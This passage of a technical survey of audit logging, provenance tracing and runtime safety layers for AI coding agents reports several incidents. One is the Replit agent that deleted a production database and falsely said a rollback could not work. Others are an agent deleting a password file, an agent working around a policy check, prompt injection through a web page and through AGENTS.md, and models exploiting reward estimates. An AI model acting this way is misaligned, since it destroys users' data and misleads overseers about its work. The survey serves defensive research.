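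That last claim was false. On 19 July, in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". He could have learned this from Replit's quick-start guide. The Stack's *vibe coding ceo deletes production database* quotes the guide's description of a rollback, which includes reversing database changes.

The agent correctly reported the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. Its claim that it panicked cannot be checked, because the only evidence is the agent's own statement. The account therefore contained a true statement, a false one and one that could not be checked, and Lemkin could not tell them apart by reading it.

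Analytics India Magazine reported that "The AI's own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", apparently referring to the agent's replies in Lemkin's screenshots. Those replies were not useful as logs. Trying the rollback settled whether the deletion could be reversed. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

### How evidence disappears

A destructive command can also delete the evidence of what it did. The script that deleted 48,218 files in September also deleted git's logs. A malicious program can do the same on purpose. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that adds an attacker's key to the user's account and deletes the system's audit log.

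Recovery can destroy evidence too. The Replit guide lists "AI conversation context" among the things a rollback discards, so the rollback that restored Lemkin's data could also have removed the conversation in which the agent admitted the deletion. Lemkin had posted screenshots on X, which a rollback couldn't delete. Replit now has separate recovery methods for development and production databases, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Its Core plan keeps seven days of history for production databases, so an investigator has only that long to use the history to check what a table used to contain.

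In long sessions, evidence is lost more gradually, as summaries replace older exchanges in the agent's prompt. The full log may still be on disk, but unless the agent reads it, its explanation of an early command is partly guesswork.

Investigators may lack evidence because nobody recorded it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or worked around a rule.

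### Keeping the abandoned state

YoloFS avoids this kind of loss because, as mentioned earlier, its journal keeps the states that an agent abandons. Suppose an agent has just taken snapshot 1. It runs a linter that deletes two files, sees the list of changes and goes back. The end of the journal then contains these entries:

1. Marker: snapshot 1
2. Delete `a.js`
3. Delete `b.js`
4. Marker: snapshot 2
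5. Marker: travel to snapshot 1

YoloFS adds the fifth entry, whereas a ZFS rollback would leave only the first. It rebuilds the current files by working backwards through the travel markers and skipping the part of the journal that each one abandoned. Both deletions stay in the journal, so the user can review them even though they no longer affect the current files.

YoloFS also records permission events in the journal. Whenever it blocks an access or asks the user about one, it records the path, the operation and the outcome. It also records each change the user makes to a rule. The agent's commands can't alter the journal because YoloFS stores it on the real filesystem, which they can't access directly.

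The journal still omits reads that a rule already allows, so it might not show that a program opened a file it had no reason to open. YoloFS also clears the journal and the stored files if the user rejects the whole session. Users are most likely to do this after serious damage, when they most need the record, so they should copy the journal before rejecting the session.

### A sufficient record of one deletion

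A record needs about eight items to establish who deleted a file, with whose permission and with what consequences. The table fills them in with invented details for an agent that deletes a password file while tidying a folder, as Claude Code did in the tests of overeager behaviour.

| Item | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Tidy up the config folder" | Whether the task called for the deletion |
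| Acting identity | Account `ana`, Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6, session 83 | Whether a person or an agent acted, and which model |
| Policy in force | Version 12: deletions need approval | Which rules applied at the time |
| Approval | None | Whether a person agreed to this deletion |
| Command as executed | `rm config/.env.old`, run in `/home/ana/shop` | What ran once the shell had filled in any variables |
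| Prior contents or their hash | Encrypted copy, SHA-256 hash | What was lost |
| Effects | One file deleted, no other changes | Whether the command did more than its text suggests |
| Result | Exit code 0 at 10:02:07 | Whether the command finished, and when |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. It can confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the deleted file, but it can't restore the file. The identity should include the model because a harness can change models during a session, as happened before Guillemot's home directory was deleted.

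A good approval record includes the exact command or path and comes from a system that the agent doesn't control. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. The company's rules require a separate authorisation server to issue a permission for that recipient and attachment, but the server has none on file. The confirmation shows only that the chat program logged a click under the user's account. Likewise, a user who answers "yes" to "shall I tidy up?" has not approved deleting the only copy of a password.

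An entry of "None" shows that the agent broke the rule only if the approval log is complete. For another email in Zhao's case, that hour's permission log was lost when the company moved its storage. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because a permission missing from the records may still have existed. Similarly, Nian and colleagues point out that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed it, however many events the log contains.

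The law gives little guidance on which fields to log. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027. But as Zhao notes, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Hash chains

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone can edit it without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes edits visible by storing a value with each entry that depends on all the entries before it:

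h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is the value stored with it, and H is a hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. To show the arithmetic with a toy function, let H(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + b, let h(0) = 0, and let each entry be a number.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Stored value |
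|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for a tidy-up | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent deletes `.env.old` | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3. Tests pass | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry to "Agent deletes `cache.tmp`", which has the number 46. Recalculating gives 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so the value should be 30. The log contains 29, which reveals the edit.

If the person can also rewrite the stored values, the chain alone no longer reveals the edit, but a copy of the latest value kept where they can't change it would.

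| What happened to the log | Stored values | Chain checked alone | Checked against an outside copy of the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 edited, values left alone | 12, 29, 33 | Fails at entry 2 | Not needed |
| Entry 2 edited, later values recalculated | 12, 30, 40 | Passes | Fails, because the copy is 33 |
| Entry 3 cut off the end | 12, 29 | Passes | Fails, because the copy is 33 |
| Entry 2 never logged | 12, 14 | Passes | Passes, because the copy is also 14 |

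Removing entries from the end of the chain can go undetected because the shortened chain is still valid. An outside copy reveals the removal only if it was made after the missing entry was written. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety system for robots, notes that the interval between outside copies determines how much recent history can be removed undetected. It suggests making a copy after every privileged action where the risk is high.

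*aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storing the copy in cloud storage that refuses changes or in a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes putting it on a blockchain at regular intervals. For a developer who worries only about the agent, any storage that the agent's credentials can't alter is enough. A customer who distrusts the developer's company needs more, because if a company runs both the agent and the log, outsiders still have to trust the company (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

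### Events that nobody logged

The last row of the table is the hardest case because hashing and signing cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. Only the gateway's record reveals the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

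Zhao proves that a log written only by the agent and its operators can't support a claim such as "a person approved every deletion". The log could be complete, or the agent could also have deleted a file without approval and without logging it. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so "yes" would be wrong in the second. Disproving the claim is much easier, because it takes only one genuine deletion with no matching approval in a complete approval log.

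Zhao also cites an experiment on a harness that keeps its own log. The experimenters left some events out of the log and added made-up ones, 28 in all. A hash chain over the log detected none of these changes, while a log kept outside the harness detected all of them. For shell commands, the outside record could come from the filesystem, the kernel or the remote service that carried out a request.

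### Logs that look sufficient

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how easily someone could mistake the presence of a log for evidence. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight kinds of record, such as signed permissions, histories of how data moved and logs of blocked tool calls. Each kind appears once in full and seven times with something wrong. In some cases the approval chain or the policy is missing, in others the records disagree about who acted, and in others only the final action survives.

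A scoring method tests whether the records in each case are enough to answer eight kinds of questions about one decision by an agent. The questions cover who acted, on whose authority, what operation took place, under which policy, on what basis, which data or resources it touched, which versions of the model and tools were in use, and how strongly the records are verified. Only the eight complete cases count as sufficient.

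| Method for judging the records | Judged sufficient | Wrongly judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace of the decision exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| Any record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| Any signed, chained or similar ledger record exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four standard documents are all present | 8 | 0 |
| The records pass a check designed for their type | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer, which checks each property | 8 | 0 |

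The third method accepted every case in which the approval chain or the policy was missing, because a ledger record was still there.

The percentages don't show how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov removed the evidence deliberately. A method that accepted everything would have been wrong in 56 of the 64 cases. His scorer did no better at this task than the two stricter methods. It adds a judgement on each property, but only 288 of its 512 judgements (56.25%) were correct. Its judgements on what operation the agent had carried out were correct in 16 of 64 cases. The benchmark shows that simple checks can be badly wrong, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable replacement for them.

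Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that analyses source code without running it. The program reported 617 security problems and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the 617, a tool accepted text from the model without checking it.

These findings reveal little about how well the agents keep evidence, because Nian and colleagues describe them as security measurements rather than direct measurements of whether anyone could audit the agents. They argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but untested. Some of the findings may be hard to avoid, since OpenHands and SWE-agent exist to run commands that a model writes.

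In their review of earlier research, Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they compared offered any protection against undetected changes to the records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and also found little reporting of such protection.

Speed is probably not the reason. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to reply. They built this program and the scanner themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed agent.

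They also tried to recover information after logs had disappeared, using a statistical signal hidden in the text that each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. This could help identify which agent wrote a report, but not which files a command deleted.

### Privacy and stored secrets

A fuller record is also more useful to a thief. In the `.env.old` example, the prior contents are the passwords to a live service. Commands can contain secrets too, such as the token in a web request. If nobody can delete anything from the log, those secrets stay in it indefinitely, along with any customer data the agent handled.

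Hashes let a log keep proof of what happened without keeping the contents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends leaving sensitive records off the blockchain. In the design that *aiAuthZ* describes, the chain covers hashes of the contents instead of the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the system erases the contents and logs the erasure, and the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can then prove what the system decided about each request, but nobody can restore the file from the log. If a file contains little besides a short password, though, someone with the hash can recover it by testing guesses until one matches.

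Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data protection laws such as the GDPR, which limit personal data to what is necessary. They offer no tested solution. Zhao recommends that the second, independent record contain only the fields needed to check the claim.

For a coding agent, a sensible compromise is to keep encrypted copies of deleted contents for the few weeks in which people usually discover accidents, and the other items for much longer. The safety layer should also replace known credentials with placeholders before it writes an entry. It will miss some, so access to the log has to be limited, including the agent's. Otherwise an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent search its own log for passwords.

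## Tracing damage back to the request that caused it

A record of a deletion is useful only if the request listed in it led to the listed command and effects. On a real machine, separate programs record these items in separate places, so someone has to work out which request led to which effect.

Attribution means finding a causal path from an effect back to the model interaction (a prompt and the model's reply) that led to it. For a file that `rm` deleted, the path might be:

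prompt → reply → tool call → shell → `rm` → deleted file

Each arrow stands for an event that someone could have recorded, such as the harness starting the shell. Correlation in time is weaker evidence. If a file disappears while an agent is running tests, the tests may have deleted it, but so may the user's editor or a second agent in another window. Correlation also misses effects that appear hours later.

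In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) warn against joining logs by timestamp when several programs run at once, when one process serves several requests, or when a command passes through other scripts. They argue that a wrong attribution can do more harm than an admitted gap, because it can blame one agent for what another did.

### Three logs without a common identifier

| Log | What it covers | How it identifies an event |
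|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls | Numbers for the session, the prompt and the tool call |
| Kernel | Processes, files, connections | Process number and file number |
| Remote service | Requests to its API | Credential and the service's own request number |

None of these identifiers normally appears in the other two logs. A tool call in the harness log also doesn't prove that the command ran, only that the agent requested it. A connection in the kernel log did happen, but the entry doesn't show which tool call led to it.

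Several agents working together produce even more logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Even the joined logs may not be enough to trace the request, since different ways of delegating a task among agents can leave identical logs, according to a finding cited in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026).

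### A cleanup job that runs an hour later

Suppose Ana asks an agent to stop old exports from filling up her disk. The agent writes a script, `clean.sh`, and schedules it with cron, a program that starts jobs at set times. Then the agent exits. An hour later, with no attacker involved, the script deletes everything in `exports/`, including a report Ana still needs, and uses her credential to delete the copy in cloud storage.

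The table assumes that Ana's machine keeps a full kernel log, which most laptops don't.

| Time | Harness log | Kernel log | Storage service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana's request | Nothing relevant | Nothing |
| 10:02 | File tool writes `clean.sh` | Process 4100 writes `clean.sh` | Nothing |
| 10:03 | Shell tool runs `crontab` | A child of 4100 changes the schedule | Nothing |
| 10:05 | Session ends | Process 4100 exits | Nothing |
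| 11:00 | Nothing | cron starts shell 5230, which reads `clean.sh` and starts `rm` | Deletion with Ana's credential |

Ana starts from the missing report. Using the kernel log, she traces `rm` to shell 5230 and then to cron, which has been running since she turned the computer on. If she follows only parent processes, she can't trace the deletion any further.

Ana can get further by following the file. Shell 5230 read `clean.sh`, which process 4100 wrote. Security investigators trace such links with a provenance graph, which *Minos* (2026) defines as a graph whose nodes are processes and files and whose edges are their dependencies. But process 4100 is the harness, which handled every prompt in the session, and the kernel log doesn't show which prompt led to the script. To find that prompt, Ana has to search the harness log for `clean.sh`.

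That works here because the file tool recorded the script's name. If the agent had run a Python program that created the script, the harness log might contain only the program's name. The storage service's log is even less helpful because it contains only the deletion and Ana's credential.

### AgentSight: matching the records afterwards

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search by recording the model's traffic and the machine's activity together. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Before loading such a program, the kernel verifies that it will finish and access memory only in permitted ways. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

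Traffic between the harness and the model is harder to record because it is encrypted. The harness encrypts each outgoing message by passing the plain text to a function in a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches a probe to that function and copies the text just before encryption. Another probe copies each reply just after decryption. Neither probe requires changes to the harness.

AgentSight then links replies to system events using three kinds of evidence:

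- **Descent:** It tracks which process started which, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
- **Time:** It looks for events shortly after a reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** It compares the filenames, web addresses and commands in a reply with those in the system calls that follow.

The three complement each other. If a reply contains `make clean`, the arguments identify the `make` process, and descent connects `make` to the `rm` it starts, even though the reply never mentioned `rm`. A second language model then checks the linked events for signs of trouble.

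Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight increased running time by 3.4% when the agent explored a repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%.

The AgentSight paper also reports three case studies. In the first, a web page with hidden instructions got an agent to send out a system file. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. In the second, an agent kept repeating a search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six agents worked on one project, and AgentSight showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked.

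These cases show the links can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the links are right. Their claim that the three signals "definitively establish" causes is too strong for a method that relies partly on timing and similar text.

AgentSight would also lose track of Ana's cleanup job. The shell that runs it descends from cron, not from the agent, so AgentSight discards its events. Keeping them wouldn't be enough, because a gap of an hour is far outside the time window. The name `clean.sh` would still match, but other files could have the same name.

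### Leaving a link out

ExecWeave, the system by Wong and Chen, links a command to a process only if exactly one process it observed matches the command within a set window, by default at most three seconds. If two processes match, as might happen when two agents run `python3 test.py` within a second of each other, it leaves the link out. It marks every link it makes this way as an inference.

In controlled tests, ExecWeave left out ambiguous links as intended, while a version that always picked the nearest match made false links. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process because only one candidate remained.

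This could easily happen in practice, because ExecWeave's standard collector checks for running processes only at intervals. It detected a test process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500. Many shell commands finish about that fast. On Linux, ExecWeave can avoid the gaps between checks by using `strace`, the tracer that CAPER uses to collect evidence for approvals.

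The standard collector also increased running time, by 62% for the longest test workload and 409% for the shortest. These workloads consisted almost entirely of file operations and short processes, so the relative slowdown should be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

### Marking the files an agent writes

A tool can avoid guessing afterwards by labeling the agent's work at the start and passing the label along. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for processes and files. Its eBPF programs mark the agent's process, every process it starts and every file that a marked process writes. If an unrelated process later reads a marked file, it becomes marked too.

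In one test, a script wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program then read it. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole path in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of computer. The mark survived the renaming because Agent-Warden attaches it to the file itself, not to its name. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, had no record of the independent program. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a separate workload of processes and file operations.

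All 30 runs repeated the same scripted scenario, so they show that the rules work as designed but not how the system performs during ordinary activity. The mark also doesn't identify a prompt, so in Ana's case Agent-Warden could show that the cleanup job came from the agent, but she would still have to search the session for the request behind it.

### AgentLoupe: an identifier for each interaction

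AgentLoupe, by Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, uses labels that do identify the interaction. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it assigns the next number in a sequence and passes that number on through processes, files and network connections. If Ana's request gets the number 7, the published rules imply the following steps:

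1. At 10:02, the harness carries the number 7 when it writes `clean.sh`, so AgentLoupe stores a 7 with the file.
2. At 10:03, the harness starts `crontab`. The new process inherits the 7 and passes it to the schedule file.
3. At 10:05, the harness exits, but both files keep their labels.
4. cron opens the changed schedule and takes on the 7. At 11:00, it starts a shell that inherits the 7 and opens `clean.sh`, which has the same label.
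5. The shell starts `rm`, which inherits the 7. So does the program that contacts the storage service, and AgentLoupe labels its connection as well.

Ana can now look up number 7 and find her own request without comparing times or filenames. However, the system calls that Bao and colleagues list include starting programs and writing files but not deleting files, so the record might show that `rm` ran for interaction 7 without listing every file it removed. The storage service also never receives the number, so its log still contains only Ana's credential.

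Bao and colleagues measured the added time on three tasks, with five runs each, and tested AgentSight on the same machine. The first column of figures comes from Zheng and colleagues' earlier test of similar tasks on different hardware.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retested | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
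| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's extra time comes from passing on labels. With label passing turned off, the overhead was between −0.1% and 3.1%. The negative figure can only be random variation, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. AgentLoupe's overhead is acceptable for ordinary use. On the slowest task, exploring a repository, it added about 7.5 seconds to a run of 167 seconds.

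The first of two case studies resembles Ana's case, except that the scheduled job was malicious. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five model interactions and connected the job's network activity to the interaction that created the script. In the second case study, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that agents load when they start. In a later session, the agent loaded the file and followed the instruction when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file.

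The second case also shows that an investigator who stops at the interaction nearest the damage can miss its origin. The command ran after the second user's request, but that user had asked for nothing harmful. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a similar delay within one task, in which an outdated memory from step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

A complete path doesn't show that the action was justified. In their survey of provenance for agents, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what supported it, because a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The path also can't show whether Ana's request authorised deleting a current report.

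Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have traced either case. They are very likely right, given its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

### Labels that spread too far or stop too early

The main objection to labels is that they may spread to almost everything, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. In step 4, cron itself took on the number 7, and it keeps running as long as the computer is on. If nothing removes the label, an unrelated backup at midnight will inherit it from cron, and so will the files the backup writes. By morning, much of the machine's activity could appear to come from Ana's request about exports.

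To protect against this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number and records a link to the old one instead of merging the two. It also blocks and records attempts to replace a newer number with an older one or to overwrite one session's number with another's. Users can make labels expire or exclude noisy paths. However, giving each prompt a new number doesn't help with cron, which never sends a prompt, and an expiry time short enough to clear cron's label before midnight could also erase the link to a job that runs once a month.

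In Agent-Warden, marks also spread when a marked process ends. The process that started it becomes marked, whether or not it used anything the ended process produced. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to avoid losing track of very short processes, and they acknowledge that it creates false links.

Labels can also be too coarse. If the agent wrote `clean.sh` during interaction 7 and corrected a comment in it during interaction 9, AgentLoupe's rules would label the file 9, and the deletion would appear to come from the harmless correction. The log would still contain the earlier write, but Ana would have to know to look for it.

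These tools can lose other links too. Agent-Warden doesn't detect access through memory-mapped files, which programs read as if they were part of memory, or through io_uring, a faster Linux interface for reading and writing. Its file labels disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes when the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, so a restart would presumably erase them unless something saves them first. If Ana restarted her computer at 10:30, the job would run at 11:00 without a number.

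Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured AgentLoupe's false-positive or false-negative rate, and two successful cases are too few to estimate either. Measuring these rates would require many sessions in which researchers already know what caused each effect, including long periods of ordinary activity that give labels time to spread. Until someone runs such a test, investigators can treat a label as a good lead, but it is weak evidence for blaming anyone.

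### What shared trace formats add

Companies that run large online services have long followed requests from one program to another, usually by passing an identifier along with each one. OpenTelemetry, an open project, publishes common formats for the resulting records. Its basic unit is the span, one timed step of a task, and a trace links the spans that belong to the same request.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for steps such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, and standard fields for the agent, the conversation and the model's response. This lets tools from different companies read each other's records. Recording the conversation's text is optional, and the fields for creating and invoking an agent do not include a process number or a file. The conventions are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*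 (Wang, 2026), a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

Claude Code can export its events through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's documentation, all events from one prompt share an identifier, and each tool call has an identifier that hooks also receive. The export omits prompt text and tool call details by default, so an organisation that wants to search for `clean.sh` later has to turn those details on in advance.

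Another feature, still in beta and off by default, extends the trace beyond the harness. Claude Code puts the current trace identifier in an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, which every shell command inherits. Programs that read it can add their own spans to the same trace. Claude Code also sends the identifier with web requests to MCP servers, so a cooperating remote service could include in its log the shared identifier it otherwise lacks.

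Most command-line programs, including `rm`, ignore `TRACEPARENT`. But they still inherit it, so a kernel monitor could read it from a process's environment and match the process to a tool call without guessing. Wong and Chen suggest using such identifiers where available and falling back on cautious matching elsewhere.

The identifier would not reach Ana's cleanup job, because cron starts its jobs with a fresh environment. The script's request to the storage service would then carry no identifier. Cui and colleagues point out more generally that trace identifiers don't automatically pass through a file to an independent program that reads it later.

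A span, like a tool call in the harness log, is only a report from the program that wrote it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that standards define how programs capture and exchange evidence, but don't guarantee that the evidence contains the links a particular diagnosis needs. For example, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes that a span for an API call may not identify the person's goal or the authority behind the call.

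*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records explicit links from a model call to its effect, through the tool, the decision and any human approval. It also lists any evidence missing from each chain. The runtime covers only actions that pass through it, and the paper doesn't claim to show why the model chose them.

Benchmarks have the same kind of gap as the logs. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks that test parts of an agent's provenance, such as tool use, memory or failure diagnosis, and found none that tests the complete chain.

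## Combining the parts, and faults in the safety layer itself

Approval, confinement, recovery and logging each leave gaps that the others can partly fill. For example, a sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted changes inside the project, but a snapshot can reverse the unwanted ones. Several systems therefore combine some of these functions. But a combined system has more code that can fail, and a single fault may disable several protections at once.

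### AgentWall

Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, describes a program that combines rules, approval prompts and a log. It runs either as a proxy between an agent and its MCP tools or as a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/test`:

1. The command goes to AgentWall instead of directly to the tool that would run it.
2. AgentWall compares the command with a file of rules, which can allow it, deny it or ask the user. The default file denies `rm -rf /`, which would erase the whole disk, and asks about other `rm -rf` commands.
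3. If the answer is "ask", the user sees the exact command and decides. AgentWall passes an approved command on to the tool.
4. AgentWall logs the time, the command, the decision and whether a rule or a rate limit produced it.

This command should have led to a prompt, but AgentWall denied it because its deny rule matches any command that begins with `rm -rf /`, including those that delete any absolute path. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows how crude the matching is. `rm -rf ~`, which caused a real accident, would only lead to a prompt if no other rule applies.

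It was the only failure in a test of 14 tool calls, which a script sent through the proxy on a Mac. The other calls included attempts to read a private key, delete a database table and exceed a limit of 30 calls a minute. Decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average. The test had no live agent, no user and no other system for comparison, so it shows only that most of the rules work as written. It confirmed that the log contained all 50 decisions, but nobody tried to alter the log, so the test did not check Aravind's claim that it is tamper-evident.

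Aravind acknowledges that AgentWall protects only against actions that pass through it. A harness's own shell tool doesn't normally use MCP, so its commands could bypass a proxy that handles only MCP traffic.

### Agent libOS

Agent libOS, the runtime mentioned earlier for its explicit links between model calls and effects, also controls what an agent may do. It uses capabilities, which are records that allow a particular process to perform particular operations on a particular resource. A capability can expire or allow only a set number of uses. A request for `make test` would go through these steps:

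1. The runtime identifies the process that made the request and works out which resource it affects.
2. It checks that the process is still active and has a capability for the command, that the command is within the limits set for the task and within budget, and that a rule or a person approves it. Every check must pass, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.
3. It checks the sensitivity labels on any data the command would receive. If the data is too sensitive for that destination, the command needs a one-time release from a person.
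4. Before anything runs, it saves a record of the intended action and reserves any limited-use permissions.
5. It repeats the checks in case something has changed, and then starts the command.
6. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

"Unknown" covers a crash between the last two steps. The command may have finished, so the runtime doesn't automatically rerun it. If the command rented a server, for instance, a second run could rent another.

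Once `make` starts, it can do things that the runtime doesn't control. *Agent libOS* states that an authorised shell program can use the user's full rights, and recommends a container or virtual machine where that is too risky. The runtime also can't reverse effects on outside services. For an opaque command like this, the runtime keeps a good record of who allowed what but gives little protection from the effects.

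The main test used 33 scripted tasks, with no model choosing the actions.

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects | Permitted effects wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed rules by tool category | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
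| Without approval at the point of action | 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate memory areas | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without limits on copied processes | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The first three rows are for simple comparison programs written for this test. The third is labeled "sandbox_only", but it isn't a container, a virtual machine or any other real sandbox, so the table doesn't show that Agent libOS is safer than the sandboxes people use.

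The last three rows are more informative. Removing the approval check caused no unauthorised effects, either because other checks blocked the same actions or because the tasks hardly tested it. In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and successful, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be about 20%.

### Responding to an incident

Neither system repairs damage. Wang and colleagues call recovery the remaining challenge in their survey of provenance, because most runtime systems focus on detecting or blocking harm. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) borrows incident response, a computer security procedure for finding harm, limiting it, repairing it and preventing it from happening again.

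An AIR rule names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and explains how to respond. In one example, an agent uses its Python tool to copy a sensitive file into an unprotected folder:

1. **Detection.** After the tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent inspects the folder and judges whether the incident described in the rule has occurred.
2. **Containment.** The agent deletes the exposed copy.
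3. **Recovery.** It confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and AIR ends the original task.
4. **Prevention.** The agent writes a new rule against plans to copy files from system folders into user folders. AIR checks later plans against this rule and blocks those that match before any tool runs.

Xiao and colleagues tested a coding agent running GPT-5 on 750 risky tasks in 25 categories, with one handwritten rule per category. The agent caused an incident in 567 tasks, and AIR detected 542 of them (96%). AIR produced an effective new rule for 535 incidents. These counts are not fully consistent, since one category has 25 effective rules but only 19 detected incidents.

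Recovery was much more limited. AIR repaired all 122 incidents in seven of the categories, but the researchers treated the damage in the other 18 categories, which account for 78% of the incidents, as irreversible. Those categories include deleting sensitive files and posting sensitive files online. AIR can't restore a deleted file because it doesn't save earlier versions. Combining it with a filesystem such as YoloFS would make many local deletions reversible, but not the online posts.

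The researchers had no competing system to compare with AIR. They found no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but those tasks were for a simulated household robot and a browser agent, so the result is only weak evidence about coding agents. The safe tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AIR. To save time, Xiao and colleagues suggest checking code only when it contains a risky pattern, such as Python's function for deleting files. But that would bring back the weakness of text filters, because `make clean` can delete files without containing such a pattern.

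AIR also depends heavily on the quality of its rules. When GPT-5 wrote them, detection in the coding tasks fell to about 85%. Some of GPT-5's rules required the agent to restore deleted files, which it could not do.

### The argument for a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that training can't make agents safe enough, however good the models become. Their argument has five premises:

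1. Training rewards a model according to an imperfect estimate of what people want. A model can exploit the errors in that estimate without anyone noticing, while violations of an explicit rule are easier to detect.
2. Training covers a limited range of situations, but a deployed agent can encounter anything. A list of permitted tools applies in all of them.
3. A model's account of its reasoning may be false. A log of its tool calls and their results is better evidence of what it did.
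4. Work can look finished when it isn't. Ng and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of plausible-looking program fixes in one benchmark failed when someone ran the developers' full tests.
5. Training is a single defence, so if it fails, something else has to stop the harm.

They conclude that the harness should enforce a "runtime contract" that blocks dangerous actions and requires evidence that a program can check before a task is accepted as complete. For a bug fix, the evidence would be the changed lines, the command that ran the tests, the test results and a commit linking them. In their review of 12 agent systems, only two documented an evidence requirement, and one of those was a benchmark rather than a product.

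Ng and colleagues' main evidence is a set of 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026, which includes chatbot failures as well as accidents with agents. They judged that runtime protections could have fully prevented 40 of these and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining incident, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals.

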